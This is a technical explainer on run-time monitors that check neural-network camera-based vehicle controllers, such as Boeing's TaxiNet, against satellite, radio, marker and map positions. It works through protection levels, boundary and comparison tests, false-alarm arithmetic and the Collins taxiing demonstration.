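# Checking camera-based controllers against satellite, radio, marker and map positions

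## What does it mean to check a camera-based controller against an independent position?

Some aircraft, cars, drones and vessels can steer from camera images that a neural network interprets. The network learned its task from examples, not from rules written by engineers, and its output can look the same whether it has the vehicle's position right or wrong. One safeguard compares the network's position with one from a source that involves no learning, such as satellite navigation or a surveyed map. It hands control to a simpler system when the two positions conflict or the vehicle nears a safety limit. This is a form of run-time assurance, which means supervising a system while it operates instead of relying only on tests beforehand.

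TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway on the ground, is a good example of the problem. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A short hand-written program turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

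Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in more than 4,000 half-minute flight simulator runs, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. Because some runs began as much as 8 metres off the centreline, they required only that the aircraft come within 1.5 metres of it during the first ten seconds and then stay there. The aircraft did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

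The aircraft's own shadow caused part of the trouble. It enters the camera's view shortly after noon and moves across the frame through the afternoon. On cloudless days, TaxiNet's performance rose and fell as the shadow moved, even though the runway was bright and clear. When the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator, these swings disappeared. They then repeated the failed runs, giving the steering program the true position instead of the network's estimate, and every run succeeded. The failures therefore came from the position estimate rather than the steering program, and a second position could expose that kind of error.

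Retraining helped a good deal. The best new version, trained on a broader set of images, left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, but it met the tracking requirement in just 83% and still went wrong where another runway crosses. Commercial aviation deals in far smaller failure rates, reserving the term "extremely improbable" for failures at around one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021).

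### Controller, monitor, switch and fallback

The usual way to handle such a network is to limit what it can do. While the camera controller steers, a monitor checks whether it may keep control. If it may not, a switch gives the steering to a simpler, less capable fallback, such as braking to a stop or, for a landing aircraft, going around (abandoning the approach and climbing away). Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. It predates deep learning, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the problem of trying out new controllers and updating old ones on machines where a mistake is dangerous.

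Sorting a list shows the logic more simply than controlling a vehicle does. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) supposes that engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot prove correct. They can run the fast one and check in a single pass whether its output is in order. If the output is out of order or late, they run the slow one. As long as the fast program can rearrange the items but not alter them, the final list is correct whatever that program does.

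Steering is harder to check, because nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct just by looking at it. A monitor can test whether the vehicle would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest without proof that they are correct. His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second, simpler controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can stabilise.

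Being recoverable is a stricter condition than not having failed yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. They also describe a rescue from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unreliable controller in that case was a human, but this kind of backup system works the same way whatever it supervises, which is much of its appeal for neural networks.

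A neural network is hard to verify in the way conventional flight software is verified. For conventional software, engineers trace the code back to requirements and test until they have exercised its structure, partly to show that it contains no unintended functions. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in a network's source code traces back to a design intent in that way. More testing is no substitute, because it may take hundreds of billions of hours, according to an estimate cited by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still treat complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach. They describe Simplex as a separation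 of capability from authority, in which the learned controller may propose anything but its power to act is conditional. Regulators are also still working out their position. According to the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), the third issue of European guidance on AI in aviation was a proposal open for comment until August 2026.

The network still has to be good even when it is supervised this way. An industry standard, ASTM F3269-21, allows the pattern around functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, Brat and Pai (2023) take the stricter view that the developer must still fully assure the supervised function. The TaxiNet figures suggest a practical reason to agree with them. A fallback that halted the aircraft in nearly half of all runs would leave many aircraft stopped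 on runways, which is also hazardous.

### What a non-learned source offers

A monitor needs a reference to judge the controller against, and a second neural network can be a poor one because copies tend to share their faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason to prefer a different sensor or a different method over plain replication. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) trained five versions of TaxiNet and treated disagreement among them as the alarm, but at some positions on the runway all five agreed closely on a wrong answer.

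The reference is a position source without learned parts, and engineers can list the physical causes of its errors. For satellite navigation, these include satellite clocks, orbit data, atmospheric delay, reflected signals and receiver noise. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on how receivers cross-check satellite signals, bounds these everyday errors with bell curves and adds a probability that each satellite, or a whole constellation, develops a fault. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a wing's shadow will fall in a way the training images did not cover. The reference's software is also conventional, so established verification methods suit it.

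The reference position can still be wrong. The same chapter describes faults that affect many satellites of one constellation at once. In the worst case, these faults can shift the computed position by any amount while the measurements remain consistent with each other, so no consistency check can detect them. GLONASS, the Russian constellation, has had two constellation-wide faults. A non-learned reference is also not necessarily independent. Brat and Pai require the monitor to keep working when something disables the function it supervises, and a reference that uses the same fogged lens as the network fails that requirement.

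The candidates differ a great deal in what they measure:

- Satellite navigation computes a position from the travel times of signals from several satellites, usually to within a few metres under open sky. Buildings, terrain and deliberate interference can block or distort it.
- Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) reaches centimetres by using the phase of the satellite signals together with corrections from a nearby station. It depends on counting whole wavelengths correctly, and a wrong count shifts the position.
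- An instrument landing system (ILS) sends radio beams from the ground, from which an approaching aircraft reads its deviation from the correct path. The reading is an angle, so the same deflection means fewer metres as the aircraft gets closer to the antenna.
- Printed markers, and surveyed features such as runway corners, have known positions, so ordinary geometry can work back from where they appear in an image to where the camera must be. They help only when they are in view, and they need usable light just as the network does.
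- A surveyed map records where the centreline and the edges lie. It cannot locate a vehicle by itself, but without one nobody can convert a satellite fix, which is a latitude and longitude, into a cross-track error.

### How far to trust a position

Aviation distinguishes the accuracy of a position source from its integrity. Accuracy is how close the reported position usually is to the true one, typically given as an error bound that holds 95% of the time. Integrity is how far users can trust the source to be right or to warn them in time when it is wrong. It concerns rare, large errors, at percentiles from 99.999% to 99.9999999%, according to *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia Navipedia.

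Three further quantities make integrity measurable. The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can safely tolerate. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between a dangerous error and the warning. The protection level is a bound that the true error exceeds only with a stated small probability. The receiver computes this bound from the satellites' geometry and the expected errors because it cannot measure its actual error. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the position counts as unusable.

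Availability is the share of time the source is usable. Continuity is the probability that a source usable at the start of an operation stays usable until the end. A receiver with high availability over a month can still be a poor choice for landing if its few outages tend to happen during the approach.

*Advanced RAIM* lists the requirements for LPV-200, a type of satellite-guided landing approach. The alert limit is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, and the time to alert is 6 seconds. The integrity requirement is that the probability of an error beyond these limits without a timely warning must stay below 2 in 10 million per approach. The chance of losing the service must stay below 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. For accuracy, 95% of vertical errors must be under 4 metres. If errors followed a bell curve with that spread, 35 metres would lie about 17 standard deviations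 out, and noise alone would practically never produce it. The integrity requirement is therefore about faults, and a long record of small errors is weak evidence that a source meets it.

Suppose now that the vertical protection level is 22 metres. That is below 35, so the aircraft may use the position. A satellite drops below the horizon, the geometry worsens, and the protection level rises to 60. The receiver withdraws the position, even though the actual error may be no more than it was before. Four outcomes are possible, here with made-up values:

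| Outcome | Protection level | True error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable and right | 22 m | 3 m | The check works as intended |
| Usable and dangerously wrong | 22 m | 50 m | No warning, and the monitor relies on a false position |
| Correctly flagged | 60 m | 50 m | The monitor loses its reference, for good reason |
| Needlessly flagged | 60 m | 3 m | The monitor loses a reference that was fine |

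Engineers plot the true error against the protection level in a Stanford diagram, and they call the case in the second row hazardously misleading information. If the true error in that row were 30 metres, the information would be misleading but not hazardous, because the error would exceed the protection level but not the alert limit. Larger protection levels make the second row rarer and the fourth more common, so increasing integrity this way reduces availability.

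Each operation has its own limits. A protection level of 22 metres is good enough for that approach but too large for taxiing, where Boeing wanted 1.5 metres. On one of the runways that Chakraborty and colleagues simulated, the aircraft was off the runway once it was 10 metres from the centreline. The acceptable delay is also shorter for taxiing. Their aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second, so it would travel 30 metres during a six-second delay, and with its nose 10 degrees off the line it would drift about 5 metres sideways.

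### Feeding the monitor or feeding the fallback

A reference can enter the Simplex arrangement at two points, and descriptions of these systems do not always make clear which.

In the design that Cofer presented for a taxiing aircraft, a monitor estimates cross-track error from satellite navigation, a runway database and other data, without using the network. The system responds with one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Braking in a straight line doesn't require a position, so a bad satellite signal never steers the aircraft, though it can cause a needless stop or hide a real deviation.

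Chakraborty and colleagues did the reverse. Their monitor is a learned classifier that flags camera images likely to lead to the aircraft leaving the runway. A satellite position replaces the network's estimates in the same steering formula only after the classifier flags an image. (They also tried a second fallback that slows the aircraft.) The satellite position isn't used to check the network, so if the classifier misses a failure, even a perfect satellite position goes unused. They also simulated that position as the true position plus random noise, with no lasting bias and no outages, so their experiment covers only the first row of the table above.

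A fallback may also have to work with only the sensors that remain. In simulations for *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a drone that lost its vision-based position while landing could still use its orientation and velocity to abort and fly into open space. A controller without such a plan crashed in the same situation. In a tighter setting, orientation and velocity were not enough to ensure that the drone would stay inside its permitted area.

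A single error can make both the monitor and the fallback fail if they share a reference, which designers may choose because the equipment is already on board. If the reference has drifted 8 metres to the left, the monitor detects a conflict with a camera controller that is working properly and takes control away from it. The fallback then uses the same wrong position and steers the aircraft 8 metres off the centreline. On the ground, the designer can avoid the steering error by choosing a fallback that only brakes. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep flying with whatever measurements it still has.

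## How does a monitor turn a reference position into a decision to switch?

A monitor can use either of two tests to decide whether to switch. A boundary test checks whether the vehicle is still inside its safe area, allowing for reference error and stopping distance. It ignores the camera's position. A comparison test checks whether the camera's position and the reference position agree within their expected errors, wherever the vehicle is. Both tests compare a simple sum or difference with a limit, and most of the difficulty is in getting the right numbers.

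### The boundary test

Take an aircraft taxiing along a runway 45 metres wide, so that each edge is 22.5 metres from the centreline. Its outer wheels are 3 metres from its centre, which means the centre can be 19.5 metres from the line before a wheel leaves the pavement. Call this the free half-width. The monitor should switch to the fallback when three quantities together use it up:

deviation + protection level + sideways travel ≥ free half-width

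The deviation is the size of the cross-track error according to the reference. The protection level allows for the aircraft being farther out than the reference indicates. The sideways travel is how far the aircraft will still drift outward while the system reacts and the fallback brings it to a stop:

sideways travel = sin(heading error) × (speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking))

Suppose the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second with its nose 10 degrees off the line, the system takes 1 second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 1 metre per second every second. The aircraft travels 5 metres before the brakes act and 12.5 metres while they do. About 17% of those 17.5 metres, or 3.0 metres, is sideways. That leaves 16.5 metres for the deviation and the protection level combined. The table shows how much deviation the monitor can permit at this speed and at half this speed.

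| Protection level | Permitted deviation at 5 m/s | Permitted deviation at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 15.0 m | 17.0 m |
| 15 m | 1.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 40 m | never permits operation | never permits operation |

A 40-metre protection level rules out taxiing even for an aircraft exactly on the centreline, because the reference cannot confirm that the aircraft is on the runway. With a 15-metre protection level the monitor would work, but it would take control away whenever the aircraft strayed 1.5 metres from the centreline, which is the tracking accuracy Boeing wanted in normal operation.

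*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the satellite method for calculating protection levels to a camera that locates itself from runway corners. The protection level has the form g × λ + k × σ, where λ is the largest fault that a consistency check could plausibly overlook, g is the position error that each unit of that fault would cause, σ is the ordinary noise, and k is a multiplier. A source with very little noise can therefore still have a large protection level if a fault could shift its position without the check detecting it.

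The figure of 3.0 metres of sideways travel is also optimistic, because the camera controller still steers during the one-second delay and may be turning the wrong way. If it swings the nose from 10 to 20 degrees in that second, the sideways travel grows to 5.6 metres. A cautious designer would use the worst heading the aircraft could reach before the fallback takes effect. The heading also has to come from a source other than the network, since a network that estimates the position wrongly may well get the heading wrong.

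The choice of fallback also affects how far the aircraft moves sideways before it stops. The slowing fallback Chakraborty and colleagues tried cuts speed by 0.01 metres per second for each image the classifier flags. At their rate of 25 images a second, an aircraft doing 5 metres per second would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. If it held its heading 10 degrees off the line, it would move 8.7 metres sideways, about four times as far as under the firmer braking.

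In the taxiing design that Cofer presented, the monitor checks both the current position and the predicted stopping point, and either can trigger a command to slow or halt. Halving the speed cuts the sideways travel from 3.0 metres to 1.0. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor's uncertainty time to shrink, so an aircraft that would otherwise have stopped on the runway may be able to carry on.

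### The same sum for cars and drones

A car has far less room. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has (3.6 − 1.9) ÷ 2 = 0.85 metres on each side, before any allowance for stopping. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, a study from Ford, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) get the same figure for a slightly narrower saloon after allowing for motorway curves, and 0.72 metres on motorways and 0.33 metres on local streets for the largest passenger vehicles. Heading error uses some of this room, because turning a long vehicle pushes its corners outward. On motorways they leave 0.57 metres for position error and allow up to 1.5 degrees of heading error.

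Stopping distance makes the problem much worse. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that reacts in 1 second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If it points just 1 degree away from the lane direction and brakes in a straight line, it moves 2.1 metres sideways and leaves the lane. Even with a perfect reference, it could be only about 0.4 degrees off and stay in the lane. Straight-line braking, the fallback that suits a taxiing aircraft, therefore doesn't work for a car on a motorway. The car needs a fallback that keeps steering, which requires the lane's position.

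In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, the controller plans for a fallback even during normal operation. At every step, it chooses only actions from which a fallback could still reach a safe state without using the learned perception. The boundary test is a simple version of the same idea, with one fallback and one dimension.

A less accurate reference can still be good enough to check which lane the car is in. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) allows a sideways error of 1.77 metres on wide roads for identifying the lane, but only 0.72 metres for keeping the car in it. A monitor whose reference meets only the looser limit could detect that a camera controller has the wrong lane, but not that it is drifting over the line.

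Drone operators do a similar calculation before take-off. *Operational Permit* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the European scheme, which surrounds the planned flying area with a second, outer volume. A drone that leaves the inner area must start a procedure to return, and one that leaves the outer volume must end its flight. The German guideline sizes the outer volume by assuming 1 second to react and then, for a multicopter, immediate braking to a stop. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator* applies this guideline by adding satellite error, position-holding error, map error, reaction distance and braking distance. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that can tilt 30 degrees to brake travels 10 metres during the reaction time and another 8.8 metres while braking. With 3 metres each for satellite and position-holding error and 1 metre for map error (illustrative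 values), the margin is about 26 metres.

Two of these terms are relevant to the runway calculation. Position-holding error is how far the drone strays from its planned path. Planners must estimate it in advance, but a monitor on a moving aircraft measures it directly. The runway example left out map error, which should be included. Traficom's *SORA risk assessment*, guidance from the Finnish regulator, includes errors in the definition of the path alongside navigation accuracy. If the centreline in the database could be off by half a metre, the permitted deviation shrinks by the same amount.

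### The comparison test

The comparison test flags a conflict when the two positions differ by more than their errors would normally explain:

|camera − reference| > k × √(σ_camera² + σ_reference²)

Each σ is a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and k sets how unusual a difference must be before the monitor flags it. The squares add because independent errors sometimes reinforce and sometimes cancel each other. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a satellite position with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the camera estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the combined standard deviation is 1.12 metres, so with k = 5 the monitor flags any difference above 5.6 metres.

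A threshold of 5.6 metres is wide for a system meant to stay within 1.5 metres of a line. A single check would catch a camera error of exactly 5.6 metres only half the time, because noise can push the measured difference to either side of the threshold. The error would have to reach about 9 metres for a single check to catch it 99.9% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 metres would require a combined standard deviation of 0.3 metres. That would take a much more accurate reference, and the camera's normal error would also need a standard deviation below 0.3 metres.

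A smaller k makes the test more sensitive and raises more false alarms. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the monitor runs 10 checks a second (36,000 an hour), the rates are:

| k | Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 370 | 97 |
| 4 | 1 in 15,800 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.02 |

At k = 4, an aircraft that taxis for ten minutes would stop needlessly on roughly one trip in three. At k = 5, it would do so on about one trip in 290, which still means three or four needless stops a day at an airport with a thousand daily movements.

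*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes the same trade-off from the controller's side. If the designer accepts only small perception errors as normal, the fallback will trigger often, but if the designer accepts larger errors, the controller must always keep a bigger margin to stay safe despite them.

### Why real false alarms do not follow this arithmetic

Camera errors are correlated from one check to the next, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical and whatever caused an error in one is still there in the other. In simulations for *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 taxiing runs with a network trained on clear mornings. In every run, the network's estimates deteriorated as soon as the rain began, and the aircraft left the runway. Thousands of checks in that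 rain would count as something much closer to one independent observation than to thousands.

Correlation matters most when engineers try to suppress false alarms by waiting for several in a row. If the monitor uses k = 3 but acts only after three consecutive alarms, independent errors would cause a needless switch about once in 1,400 hours, and the rule would add only a fifth of a second of delay. But if each error lasts ten seconds before a new one replaces it, an error large enough to trip one check will trip the next hundred as well. The three-in-a-row rule then filters out nothing, and the monitor switches needlessly about once an hour.

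Large errors are also more common than a bell curve predicts. A reflected satellite signal or a patch of glare, for example, might cause one error in 1,000 to come from a curve five times as wide as the expected one. The overall standard deviation would barely change, so an engineer looking at typical errors would notice little. But five standard deviations on the expected curve equal only one on the wider curve, so about a third of the errors from the wider curve would exceed that threshold. The false alarm rate at k = 5 would rise from 0.02 an hour to about 11.

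The car requirements also assume that errors follow a bell curve. Reid and colleagues aim for no more than one localisation failure in 100 million hours, which corresponds to 5.73 standard deviations on that curve. For motorways, they set an error limit of 0.57 metres and require 95% of errors to be under 0.20 metres. These two figures are consistent only if errors follow the curve that far out, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not. If large errors are more common than the curve predicts, a system could comfortably meet the 0.20-metre requirement and still exceed the 0.57-metre limit far too often.

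The camera's σ is the least reliable number in the formula. A network can estimate its own uncertainty, but that estimate is also learned. Bruvik and colleagues had no measured fault rate for neural networks that pick out runway corners, so they assumed 1 in 10,000 for each corner and left measuring it to future work. A developer can estimate σ from drives recorded in known conditions, but this gives little information about σ in other conditions, where the monitor is most needed.

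### What each test misses

The boundary test can leave a wrong estimate uncorrected for a long time. Chakraborty and colleagues found one failure in which the network mistook a marking near the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it. In the example above, an aircraft heading outward at 10 degrees moves sideways at about 0.9 metres per second. With a 1.5-metre protection level, the boundary test would not switch until the aircraft was 15 metres out, about 17 seconds after it left the centreline. A comparison test with an accurate reference could have flagged the error almost at once, while there was still room for a gentle correction. The boundary test would never switch if the network steadily followed a line 4 metres to one side of the centreline.

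The comparison test has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the consequences of an error. Chakraborty and colleagues tried labelling images as failures whenever TaxiNet's error, measured against the simulator's true position, exceeded a threshold. This is a comparison test with a perfect reference. From some starting points the network's error was large but the aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway, while from others the error was small but the aircraft ran off. Adjusting the threshold changed which images were mislabelled but did not eliminate the labelling errors. A large position error may steer the aircraft back towards the centreline or last only a moment, while a small one near the edge can be enough to send it off the runway.

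Agreement also doesn't prove that the vehicle is safe. Both sources may correctly report that the aircraft is 18 metres from the centreline, and only the boundary test would flag the problem. A poor reference also limits what the comparison can detect. With the 1-metre satellite position above, a single comparison check reliably catches only errors of 9 metres or more, and by then the aircraft may be most of the way to the boundary limit.

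The monitor should therefore respond differently to the two tests. Failing the boundary test leaves little time, so the monitor should switch to the fallback immediately. If the comparison fails well inside the boundary, slowing down is the better response, because it does little harm if the alarm is false and gives time to find out what is wrong.

### Which source is wrong?

Suppose the camera puts the aircraft 1 metre left of the centreline and the reference puts it 7 metres right. At least one of them is probably wrong, but the 8-metre difference doesn't show which. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes fault detection, establishing that something has failed, from fault identification, establishing what has failed. Its example is a test that compares obstacles found by a camera with those found by lidar, a laser scanner. When the test fails, an engineer can conclude only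 that one of the two detectors failed or that the alarm was false. If both detectors miss the same obstacle, the test may pass.

Past failure rates give some indication of which source is at fault. Suppose that the camera controller fails once in 100 hours and the reference once in 10,000 (both made-up rates), and that the comparison test uses k = 5. Over 10,000 hours, the monitor would flag about 100 camera faults and 1 reference fault, and raise about 200 false alarms. A fault is a hundred times more likely to be in the camera controller than in the reference, but most alarms involve no fault. These odds also vary by location. Beside a terminal building that reflects satellite signals, the reference could easily be the one more likely to be at fault.

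A third source can settle a disagreement between the camera and the reference. If an inertial system, which tracks movement from its own accelerations, also puts the aircraft 6.5 metres to the right, the camera is outvoted. This works for only one fault at a time. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) applies tests between pairs of modules in an example system and finds that the tests can identify a faulty module only if no other has failed. If two sources are wrong in the same way, three correct sources are needed to outvote them.

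The third source must also fail for different reasons. Cofer's design has three monitors that use no neural network: one uses satellite signals, one finds the centreline in the camera image with conventional edge detection, and one uses inertial measurements. The edge detector works differently from the network, but glare could make both fail. The design also uses the edge detector's estimate to reset the satellite position, which stops that position from drifting. But if the edge detector is following the wrong line during a reset, the satellite and edge-detection monitors will then agree on the wrong position.

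Cofer's system selects one monitor rather than taking a vote. It uses the satellite monitor by default, switches to the edge detector if satellite signals are missing or their estimated error is larger than the detector's, and uses the inertial monitor if neither is available. Choosing the source with the smallest stated error is sensible for ordinary noise, but it gives no protection against a source that is badly wrong and has a small stated error.

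*Monitoring of Perception Systems* includes a test of whether a computed movement is possible for the vehicle, which can sometimes identify a wrong position without a vote. The taxiing aircraft above moves less than 0.1 metres sideways between checks, so a position that jumps 2 metres sideways in the tenth of a second between checks implies a speed of 20 metres per second and must be wrong. The test works just as well on the reference as on the camera. It does not catch slow changes. A reference that drifts by 0.05 metres per check passes every time, but is 15 metres off after 30 seconds.

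A monitor may also find signs of trouble within a single source. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) suggests counting the distinct points that a vision system finds in an image, since a low count means that the camera may be facing a blank surface. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), a network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close, and a check of whether the runway corners fitted together flagged the error without any outside reference. This evidence is most useful after two sources disagree, when it can help the monitor decide which one to trust.

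If the vehicle can stop safely, the monitor does not have to decide which position is right. It can run the boundary test on both the camera-based position and the reference position and brake if either puts the vehicle too close to the edge, or it can brake whenever the two disagree for long enough. Every reference fault and every false alarm then causes a stop. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so its monitor has to pick a source or choose a manoeuvre that is safe whichever position is right.

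The monitor must also decide when to return control to the network. If it does so as soon as the difference falls below the threshold, noise near the threshold will switch the steering back and forth. Cofer's system adds a check on whether the current images resemble the training data, and uses it to let the network resume after a temporary slowdown or halt. A lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away would also reduce back-and-forth switching.

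### Comparing the same point at the same moment

All of this assumes that the two positions describe the same point on the vehicle, at the same time, in the same coordinates. If they don't, the monitor will detect conflicts even when both sources are correct.

Timing errors mostly shift a position along the direction of travel. If the network takes 0.2 seconds to process an image and the monitor compares the result with the newest satellite position, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second has moved 1 metre in the meantime. If it is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, only 0.17 metres of that is sideways, so the cross-track comparison is barely affected. On a landing approach at 70 metres per second, the aircraft moves 14 metres during the same delay. The remedy is to record when the camera took each image and work out the reference position for that instant. The clocks must also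 keep the same time. GPS time has been 18 seconds ahead of civil time (UTC) since 2017, so a program that uses one in place of the other will misplace the taxiing aircraft by 90 metres.

Offsets between instruments matter more for cross-track error. A satellite receiver reports the position of its antenna, and TaxiNet's camera was on the right wing. If the camera sits 5 metres to the right of the antenna and nobody corrects for it, the two positions differ by about 5 metres even when both are correct. An offset along the fuselage is harder to spot because it matters only when the aircraft is at an angle to the centreline. An antenna 10 metres ahead of the main wheels is directly above the centreline when the aircraft is aligned with it, but 1.7 metres farther to the side than the wheels at a 10-degree heading. In the comparison test above, that difference would raise false alarms from 0.02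 an hour to about 10 an hour for as long as the aircraft held that heading, because it leaves less of the 5.6-metre threshold for ordinary error.

The boundary test needs the position of the wheels, which may not be the point that the controller steers. Zhang, Poupart-Lafarge and colleagues, in *A software architecture for autonomous taxiing of aircraft*, cite the rule that pilots should keep the cockpit over the centreline. In a turn, the main wheels follow a tighter path than the cockpit. If they are 10 metres behind the cockpit, and the cockpit exactly follows a centreline of 30 metres radius, they will be 1.7 metres inside the line in a steady turn.

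To convert a latitude and longitude into a cross-track error, the monitor needs the runway's exact direction, and any mistake in that direction causes an error that grows with distance. If the direction is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the computed centreline is 5 metres out of place at the far end of a 3-kilometre runway. Angles matter even more when a camera measures from far away. At 2 kilometres, turning the camera by 1 degree shifts the view about as much as moving it 35 metres sideways. This largely explains why Bruvik and colleagues found cross-track protection levels in the tens of metres at that distance when the camera's orientation had to be estimated from its own images, but about 2.5 metres when another instrument supplied it. The smaller figure assumes the supplied orientation is exact, so any error in it or in the camera's mounting angle must be added.

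A simulator can avoid most of these problems. In *PASS*, a simulation system for landing approaches (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single trajectory file drives the virtual cameras and also serves as the true position. All the data share one clock, and explicit conversions lead from global coordinates through the runway, the aircraft and the camera to the image. On a real aircraft, engineers have to measure each of those links. One simple check is to drive along the same centreline in both directions. An uncorrected sideways offset between the instruments stays on the same side of the aircraft, so it switches sides of the runway when the aircraft turns round, whereas an error in the database's centreline stays on the same side of the runway.

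## What happened when such monitors were placed over a neural taxiing controller?

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, ran the most direct test. In 2020 it presented a set of non-learned monitors placed over a Boeing taxiing network. Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, funded the work. Other groups have tried monitors on the same task or a close copy, usually with a learned component inside the monitor. None of the published results includes a run in which the reference position was seriously wrong.

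### The Collins and Boeing demonstration

Cofer, who presented the work for Collins, set two goals for the system around the network. The aircraft had to stay on the runway or taxiway, and it should not stop there unnecessarily. The system used the three monitors described earlier, preferring satellite, then edge detection, then inertial.

The satellite monitor did not simply read off the receiver's latitude and longitude. It took the receiver's velocity and added up the sideways part of it over time:

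new cross-track error = old cross-track error + speed × sin(angle to the runway) × time step

An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second, 2 degrees off the runway's direction, drifts sideways at 0.17 metres per second. Over 30 seconds, the monitor would add 5.2 metres to its estimate of the aircraft's sideways position. Receivers typically measure velocity to within a few centimetres per second, so the estimate is smooth and reacts quickly. But it depends on a correct starting position, and small errors accumulate. A steady sideways error of 3 centimetres per second would come to 1.8 metres after a minute, and to 18 metres over the ten minutes it takes to taxi along a 3-kilometre runway at 5 metres per second.

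To correct this drift, the edge detector supplied a position that reset the satellite monitor. The inertial monitor, which drifts fastest because it adds up accelerations, started from the better of the other two estimates.

The selected estimate went to a component that Cofer calls the contingency manager, which also used braking data and a runway database. It issued the NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command, and only NORMAL left the network in full control of the aircraft.

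Collins used formal specifications to generate the software that chose the monitor and issued the commands, along with a proof that the software met those specifications. The proof covers the logic but not the positions fed into it, so even correct logic will issue NORMAL to an aircraft that is leaving the runway if the selected monitor puts it on the centreline.

### Networks trained for the wrong time of day

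The team deliberately trained some networks badly to see the monitors act. One network learned only from morning images and then had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Cofer showed this run first without the monitors, as an example of unsafe behaviour, and then with them, when they intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Another network learned only from afternoon images and taxied at noon, when the predicted cross-track error triggered the SLOW and HALT commands.

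This is a realistic way for a network to fail. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) analyses a similar taxiing network at NASA that was trained only on images from 9 am. The network did well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 pm. By mid-afternoon the aircraft's shadow lay on the runway in front of the camera and the system effectively stopped working, much as Fremont and colleagues had found with TaxiNet.

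The Collins demonstration is weak evidence. Cofer showed three runs but did not give the total number of runs, the cross-track errors in metres or the number of needless stops, although avoiding needless stops was one of the two goals. There was no unmonitored run of the afternoon-trained network for comparison, so the results don't show whether it would have left the runway or only wandered.

Cofer also did not say whether the runs took place in a simulator or on an aircraft, though the fixed clock times suggest a simulator. The programme's website, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, describes only a "simulated defect" in a learned component on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, which does not settle the question. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a companion conference paper, presents the work only as a demonstration of how several technologies could be used to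 ensure safe operation.

The demonstration shows that simple position checks can catch a network that fails badly. This is the easiest kind of failure for a boundary test to catch, because the aircraft heads for the edge. A network that was occasionally wrong by 2 or 3 metres would have been a harder test, and a better measure of how often the monitors stop an aircraft unnecessarily.

Cofer raised a more general doubt about whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because the fallback only has to brake. Even if an edge detector can find the centreline, the network is still useful because the controller needs a good estimate all the time. The monitor can tolerate an error of a metre or two and can use another source when the paint is worn.

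### How an image error gets into the satellite monitor

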